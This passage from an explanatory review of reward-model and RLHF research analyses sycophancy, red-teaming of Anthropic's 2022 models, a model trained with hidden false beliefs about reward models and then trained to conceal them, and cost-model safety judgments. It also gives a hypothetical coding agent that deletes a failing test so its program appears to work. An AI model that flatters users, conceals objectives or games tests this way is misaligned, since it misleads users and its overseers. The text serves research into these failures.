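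|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, before safety training | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0% | 67.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
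| RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

RL had the best safety scores for both models, but its lead over SFT with the STAR-1 dataset was only 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. The choice of SFT dataset made a much larger difference. On the DeepSeek model, STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39, while SafeChain didn't raise it. RL also preserved reasoning well, except that Qwen3-8B lost about a point on GPQA-Diamond. The table has no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

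Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain each DeepSeek version was about its next word after words such as "wait" and "hmm", where a model often reconsiders its reasoning. All versions processed the same text. The average entropy, a measure of this uncertainty, was 3.12 on math problems before safety training, 3.00 after RL and 2.73 after SFT. So RL changed the model less than SFT did on a subject the safety training didn't cover, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account.

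The safety tests used new sets of questions, but training and testing both involved harmful requests, so it is hard to tell how large the shift was. The study also doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests that merely sounded risky. An AIR-Bench score of 0.66 suggests that the RL-trained DeepSeek model still failed to refuse about a third of the requests. Jia and colleagues didn't check whether its own reward model would score each of those answers below a refusal of the same request, and it may well score some of the unsafe answers higher.

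### Does the 2026 bound cover shifted inputs?

The 1/√n bound that Li and colleagues proved for RLHF policies doesn't cover shifted inputs in general, because it concerns new prompts from the same distribution as the n training prompts. The proof also assumes that the true reward for every training answer is available, which removes the reward model's errors from the problem. The reward has to be linear:

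r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a list of numerical features of the answer and θ* is a list of their true weights. The policy has the same form as the KL-penalized optimum, with θ · φ(x, y) in place of the reward and β set to 1, and training adjusts θ.

The most important assumption is feature coverage. The training prompts must cover nearly every direction in which features can vary, and the part they miss must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Li and colleagues assume this holds for any prompt.

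A small version of the Zuma example shows what happens when coverage fails. Each answer has two features, one for accuracy and one for agreeing with the user. The reward is 2 points for accuracy and nothing for agreement, so θ* = (2, 0). Every user statement in training is true, so accurate answers always agree with the user and have features (1, 1), while inaccurate ones have features (0, 0). Any θ whose two weights add up to 2 is optimal on these prompts. Gradient ascent from the reference model, where θ = (0, 0), raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1).

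Now the user claims that Zuma is still president. A correction has features (1, 0) and a confirmation has features (0, 1). The reward correctly favors the correction, giving it 2 points and the confirmation 0, but the policy's weights give both a value of 1, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the reference model confirms the claim 90% of the time, the trained policy does too, whereas the optimal policy would confirm it 55% of the time.

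More training prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the missing direction never appears in them. The coverage assumption excludes this case, so the bound doesn't address the kind of underdetermination that correct rewards can't remove. Some steps of the proof compare policies on individual prompts, so the argument might extend to unfamiliar prompts whose features the training prompts did cover, but a developer would first have to know that those features were covered.

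The guarantees for practical training are also weak. In the proof, stochastic gradient ascent, which updates the policy on one prompt at a time, needs about n⁴ steps to match the 1/√n rate. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, that is nearly 10¹⁸ steps. This is a worst-case calculation, so real training may need far fewer. The paper's experiments are simulations with 24 or 32 features and no language model.

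### Lower failure rates and the policy's goal

In the rule-scored tasks, the policy's failure rate is also the rate at which the reward would correctly score a right answer above the policy's. In the text version of the navigation task with relative directions, RL reduced this rate from 19.2% to 8.2% of moves, while more SFT raised it to 98.7%. So better generalization can make disagreement with the reward much less common.

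This doesn't mean the policy has adopted the reward as its goal, because a policy that simply follows the instructions in each prompt would improve in the same way. In the inconsistent Sokoban test, following the instructions didn't earn the reward. The scorer rewarded only the old words for moves, and the RL-trained Qwen policy solved none of these puzzles. This wasn't a mistake, since no policy could have known from the prompt how the scorer worked. But it shows that the policy succeeded with renamed moves by following the written instruction, which happened to be what the scorer rewarded in the other tests.

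An average can also hide a consistent fault. Suppose that 5% of new prompts contain a false statement by the user. A policy that confirms all of these statements and fails on 10% of the other prompts has an overall failure rate of 14.5%. A policy that fails on 20% of every kind of prompt has a higher overall failure rate, but it corrects 80% of the false statements. To tell the two apart, researchers need separate results for prompts where a habit rewarded in training, such as agreeing with the user, now leads to a low-scoring answer.

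## When a deployed model misbehaves, would its reward model have objected?

Whether the reward model would have penalized the misbehavior depends on the kind of failure. Reward models often score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction, so they would not have penalized much of the sycophancy that users see. The evidence on harmful answers is mixed. One preference model could pick out safer answers during human red-teaming, but in another system the scoring model rated as acceptable at least a third of the harmful answers that remained after training.

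The table sorts five cases by the reward model's likely judgment. "Endorsed" means the reward model scores the bad answer above a good alternative or classifies it as safe.

| Failure | Likely verdict | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting | Unknown | Labelers probably disagreed about such answers. |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | Endorsed on about 30–40% of test prompts | The reward models may not be the ones that trained the policy under test. |
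| Odd habits of a model with false beliefs about reward models | Unknown | A real reward model might not share the preferences the model expects. |
| Harmful answers from Anthropic's 2022 models | Partly rejected | Low scores came without a comparison answer. |
| Harmful answers from a policy with its own cost model | Some rejected, some endorsed | Published counts give only upper and lower limits. |

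### InstructGPT and harmful requests

The largest InstructGPT model, which had learned in training to answer questions, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3, the model it was trained from, only continued the prompt with more questions like it.

Shah and colleagues list the shoplifting advice as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that training included few harmful requests. On innocent questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would cause harm" lead to the same behavior, so correct rewards could have produced either policy. A reward model that had learned the second rule, which was the intended one, would have scored the advice below a refusal.

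But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. Labelers who followed that instruction might have preferred the advice, and the reward model would have learned to score it highly. In that case the policy did what it was rewarded for, and the fault lay in the instructions to labelers. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for such answers were probably quite noisy, because some labelers would have favored the harmful answer and others the refusal.

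Noisy labels could also leave the reward model with no clear preference between giving the advice and refusing. If labelers split evenly, the Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to give both answers about the same score. Reinforcement learning would then do little to change how often the policy gives each one, so a habit of answering everything, learned from the SFT examples, would survive. Even a 60–40 split in favor of refusing would produce a score gap of only log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points.

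OpenAI could find out whether the reward model prefers the advice to a polite refusal by scoring both as responses to the same request. If the reward model ranked the refusal higher, the accuracy of that ranking would still depend on the judge's instructions, since a judge told to put helpfulness first might prefer the advice.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, often grows during preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this growth to the reward. It cites Perez and colleagues (2022), among others, for the finding that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. It also cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that human comparisons were more likely to favor answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward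 model that fits such comparisons well will tend to reward agreement.

To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user asks a factual question and adds a guess. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says the answer is probably yes. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's earlier answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The researchers scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

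The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones. These cases were slightly more common when the prompt challenged an earlier answer than when it suggested a wrong one.

The exact rate is less certain than the pattern because the two instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident, encouraging prose would appear to favor agreement. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. One template has the user suggest the correct answer, and one sample prompt has the user guess that the model's favorite color is blue.

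On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the corrections scored higher on average. If a policy still agreed with the user on those prompts, its reward model might have objected. But an average over many possible answers can hide the verdict on the answers a policy actually gives, as the mathematics of the KL-penalized optimum shows. Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with the user's mistake. Training changes that probability by

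p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty's price.) Suppose the reference model confirms the false claim about Zuma 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every confirmation 1 point above every correction. With β = 1, the optimal policy confirms the claim 40% of the time.

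Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is close to zero when the reference model is already confident of the right answer, because p · (1 − p) is then tiny. This protection depends on a fairly strong KL penalty. If the reference model confirms the claim 1% of the time, the optimal policy confirms it 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 0.1.

The exponential also gives rare, very high scores a large influence. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time and corrections always score 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, but one in ten is charming enough to score 4, so agreeing answers average −0.5. With a strong penalty (β = 10), agreement falls slightly, to 49%. With a weaker one (β = 1), it rises to 85%, and about 94% of the agreeing answers are charming ones. The reward model would then score nearly all of the policy's sycophantic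 answers above corrections, even though the reference model's agreeing answers score below corrections on average.

Surveys of labelers can mislead in a similar way. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, agreement earns a higher average reward than correction exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the average reward slightly favors correction.

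The paper also conjectures, without testing it, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, whereas an independent labeler is less likely to share the mistake.

To test whether the reward gap predicts behavior, Shapira and colleagues used each prompt's average scores to divide the prompts into two groups. They then applied best-of-N sampling to an SFT model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The reward model could therefore steer the SFT model toward corrections on most prompts.

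A PPO policy trained from the same SFT model was more sycophantic than that model across the full set of prompts. This doesn't show that the policy acted against its rewards. If agreement rose from 40% to 70% on 35% of prompts and fell from 40% to 30% on the rest, overall agreement would still rise from 40% to 44%. The paper also doesn't establish that the public reward models it tested were used to train this policy.

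Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents any increase is

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the first Zuma example, λ is 1, which removes the confirmation's advantage and leaves the policy at its original 20%. The corrected reward then scores the two answers equally, so it would not object to the 20% that remain. The method also requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, and training may exploit that program's errors.

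### A model with false beliefs about reward models

A policy can also act on a mistaken idea of what a reward model prefers. Marks and colleagues (2025) built such a policy for an auditing game, in which researchers tried to discover its hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal them. One was that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

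*Diff Mining* looks for such hidden training by comparing the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. The words that became more likely included "chocolate" and, on Spanish text, the names of colors. The colors matched another of the false beliefs, that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color word. Marks and colleagues had held this belief back for testing, so the colors suggest that the model's habits extended beyond the biases its training had directly encouraged.

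The model's beliefs about reward models are false, so its expectations are not evidence of how a real reward model would score its responses, and we can't conclude that the policy and its reward model agree and are both wrong. A sound reward model might well rank a savory recipe with chocolate below the same recipe without it. The policy would then be lowering its score while trying to raise it. Someone would have to score both recipes to find out.

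### Attacks on Anthropic's 2022 models

Early experiments at Anthropic come closer to a direct test, because they used the same preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) to train one policy and to filter the answers of another. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. The workers made 38,961 attempts against models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

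At each size, one version of the assistant was an ordinary language model whose prompt contained 14 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. A second version used rejection sampling, a form of best-of-N. The prompted model generated 16 answers, and the worker saw the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. For a third version, the researchers trained the prompted model with RLHF to maximize the same preference model's score. They had trained the preference model on workers' judgments during attacks on the largest prompted model.

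The prompted models were about as easy to attack as plain language models, but rejection sampling made them much harder to attack. Rejection sampling changed only one thing, which was that the preference model selected among the prompted model's answers, so the preference model could distinguish more harmful answers from less harmful ones under attack.

At every turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two answers. If both were random answers from the prompted model, the more harmful one should lie on average at the 33rd percentile of harmlessness. This filter, which keeps the best two of 16, should raise that average to the 88th percentile, provided that the preference model ranks answers as the worker would.

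At the smaller sizes, rejection sampling also resisted attacks better than RLHF, as we would expect if the RLHF policies had failed to learn distinctions that their preference model could make. But at 52 billion parameters, the two had about the same average harmlessness score, so any such failure had disappeared on that measure.

Other explanations also fit the smaller models' results. RLHF may have stopped before it shifted the policy's answers as far as selecting from 16 samples would. The filtered answers came from the prompted model, so they don't show what the RLHF policy could have written. Ganguli and colleagues also observed that answers chosen by rejection sampling tended to avoid harm by being evasive. A preference model that rewards evasive answers can make a model harder to attack without making it better.

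The researchers also scored the conversations with the preference model, taking the assistant's lowest score in each one. RLHF improved the average, but some conversations with RLHF models still scored very low. In one example, the assistant went along with a harmful line of questioning and made up information before refusing. Scores tended to be low when workers rated the attack as successful, though the match was imperfect.

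This is close to a published case of a reward model giving its own policy's misbehavior a low score, but without a comparison answer, the low score doesn't show that the reward model would have preferred a different answer.

The experiment produced suitable pairs, because workers saw two answers at each turn and chose the more harmful one. The RLHF models faced 7,871 attacks, most of which lasted one to four turns. Scoring both answers with the preference model would show how often it ranked the more harmful one lower. In each such case, the preference model would have correctly rejected an answer that the policy could have avoided, since the policy also wrote the less harmful one. Both answers might still be harmful, so the comparison would also need a separate judgment of whether the less harmful one was acceptable.

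Human judgments of these conversations were not very consistent. Three reviewers and the original worker rated the success of the same attacks, and their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A study of how accurately a reward model rejects misbehavior would need several judges for each pair.

Anthropic's staff also got the RLHF model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the released data. The preference model's scores for these answers are unknown. If its training data also lacked such attacks, it might have given them high scores for playing the part well.

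### A cost model's verdict on its own policy

Some systems train a separate model, called a cost model, to score harm. Safe-RLHF, a method from 2024, trains the policy to maximize a helpfulness reward and keep its average cost below a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called CS-RLHF. Its cost model learns from answers that people labeled safe or unsafe, and training applies a fixed penalty when the average cost exceeds the limit.

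Both kinds of cost model are trained at least partly on labels for single answers, so a developer can use either one to judge an answer without comparing it to another.

Pandit and colleagues had each policy answer 1,000 test prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Both cost models then judged the answers, and human experts reviewed them. The published counts include the experts' verdicts only for answers a cost model had marked safe, but they still bound how often each cost model objected correctly to its own policy's answers.

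| Result for 1,000 answers | Safe-RLHF policy, Safe-RLHF cost model | CS-RLHF policy, CS-RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model marked safe | 94 | 898 |
| Marked safe, but experts disagreed | 8 | 56 |
| Cost model marked unsafe | 906 | 102 |
| Marked unsafe correctly | Between 64 and 278 | At most 102 |

The limits for Safe-RLHF come from the other cost model's labels for the same answers. That model labeled 786 of them safe, and experts confirmed 714 of those labels and rejected 72. The policy therefore gave between 72 and 286 unsafe answers, and its own cost model missed 8 of them.

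The Safe-RLHF cost model would have flagged nearly every unsafe answer, but it flagged almost every answer as unsafe, and at least 628 of its 906 flags (69%) were wrong. For example, it flagged an answer that told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith.

The same cost model also marked 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe on Safe-RLHF's own test data, so the new prompts don't explain these errors. Pandit and colleagues blame the model's sensitivity to alarming words and its training on comparisons. Five answers to one prompt provide five safety labels but ten comparisons, and Pandit and colleagues show in a simplified calculation that the comparisons can push a safe answer's score over the threshold. The error rate is so high that it is also worth checking whether they applied the threshold correctly. A cost model with a badly placed threshold could still rank harmful answers correctly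 against harmless ones.

The CS-RLHF result is more informative. The cost model flagged 102 of the policy's answers and passed 56 others that experts judged unsafe. Even if every flag was correct, it missed 56 of 158 unsafe answers, or 35%, and any incorrect flags would make that share larger.

On a fixed set of answers, a cost model of the same design, trained on Safe-RLHF's data, flagged 526 of 534 unsafe examples (98.5%). The difference in data may explain some of the gap, but mild overoptimization probably adds to it, because training mainly removes the harmful answers that the cost model flags. A deployed policy's failures are therefore a poor sample for judging how often reward models and policies disagree.

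A further experiment replaced the cost model and the penalty method used in training, first separately and then together. Experts judged 64.0% of the original Safe-RLHF policy's answers safe. Replacing only the cost model raised this to 75.3%, replacing only the penalty method raised it to 70.3%, and replacing both raised it to 93.6%. Some of the original policy's failures therefore came from poor scores and some from how training used those scores.

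Pandit and colleagues also tried best-of-10 selection, which might show whether a cost model can remove harmful answers that its policy still writes. Each policy wrote 10 answers to each of 80 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers kept the answer with the highest value of

r − λ · max(c − d, 0)

where r is the helpfulness reward, c is the cost, d is the limit on cost and λ sets the size of the penalty. A human expert judged 49 of the selected Safe-RLHF answers safe, compared with 76 of those from CS-RLHF.

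These figures compare two systems after selection, so they don't show the effect of selection. Measuring it would require the share of safe answers among single samples for the same 80 prompts. The closest available figures come from the experiment with the replaced parts, which used one answer per prompt.

| Answers judged safe | One answer per prompt | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 64.0% | 61.3% |
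| CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 95.0% |

Selection made no visible difference, but the prompts may have differed, and with only 80 of them the 61.3% figure could be off by about 11 points either way. If selection did nothing for Safe-RLHF, its scores may have failed to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, or all 10 answers to many prompts may have been unsafe. The experts' verdicts on all 800 answers from each policy would distinguish these explanations.

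### What a developer would have to disclose

Developers sometimes attribute a failure to the training signal. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behavior to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. If the reward was at fault, the reward model probably gave the bad answers high scores. But this kind of explanation describes a general trend and doesn't identify which answers would have scored highly.

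For newer models, too, a description of the misbehavior is not enough to identify its cause. Suppose a developer reports that a coding agent deleted a failing test so that its program would appear to work. The grader used in training might have rewarded such deletions because it checked only whether the remaining tests passed. Or it might have penalized every deletion, but what the agent learned didn't carry over to a new kind of project. An outsider couldn't tell which had happened unless the developer also disclosed how the grader scored the deletion.

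The disclosure could be short. It would include the bad answer, a better answer to the same prompt, and the score for each from the reward model or grader that trained the policy. It would also state whether training included similar prompts and how the bad answer would have scored during training. If several reward models trained the policy in turn, the developer should report the scores from each, because a later one might penalize behavior that an earlier one rewarded.
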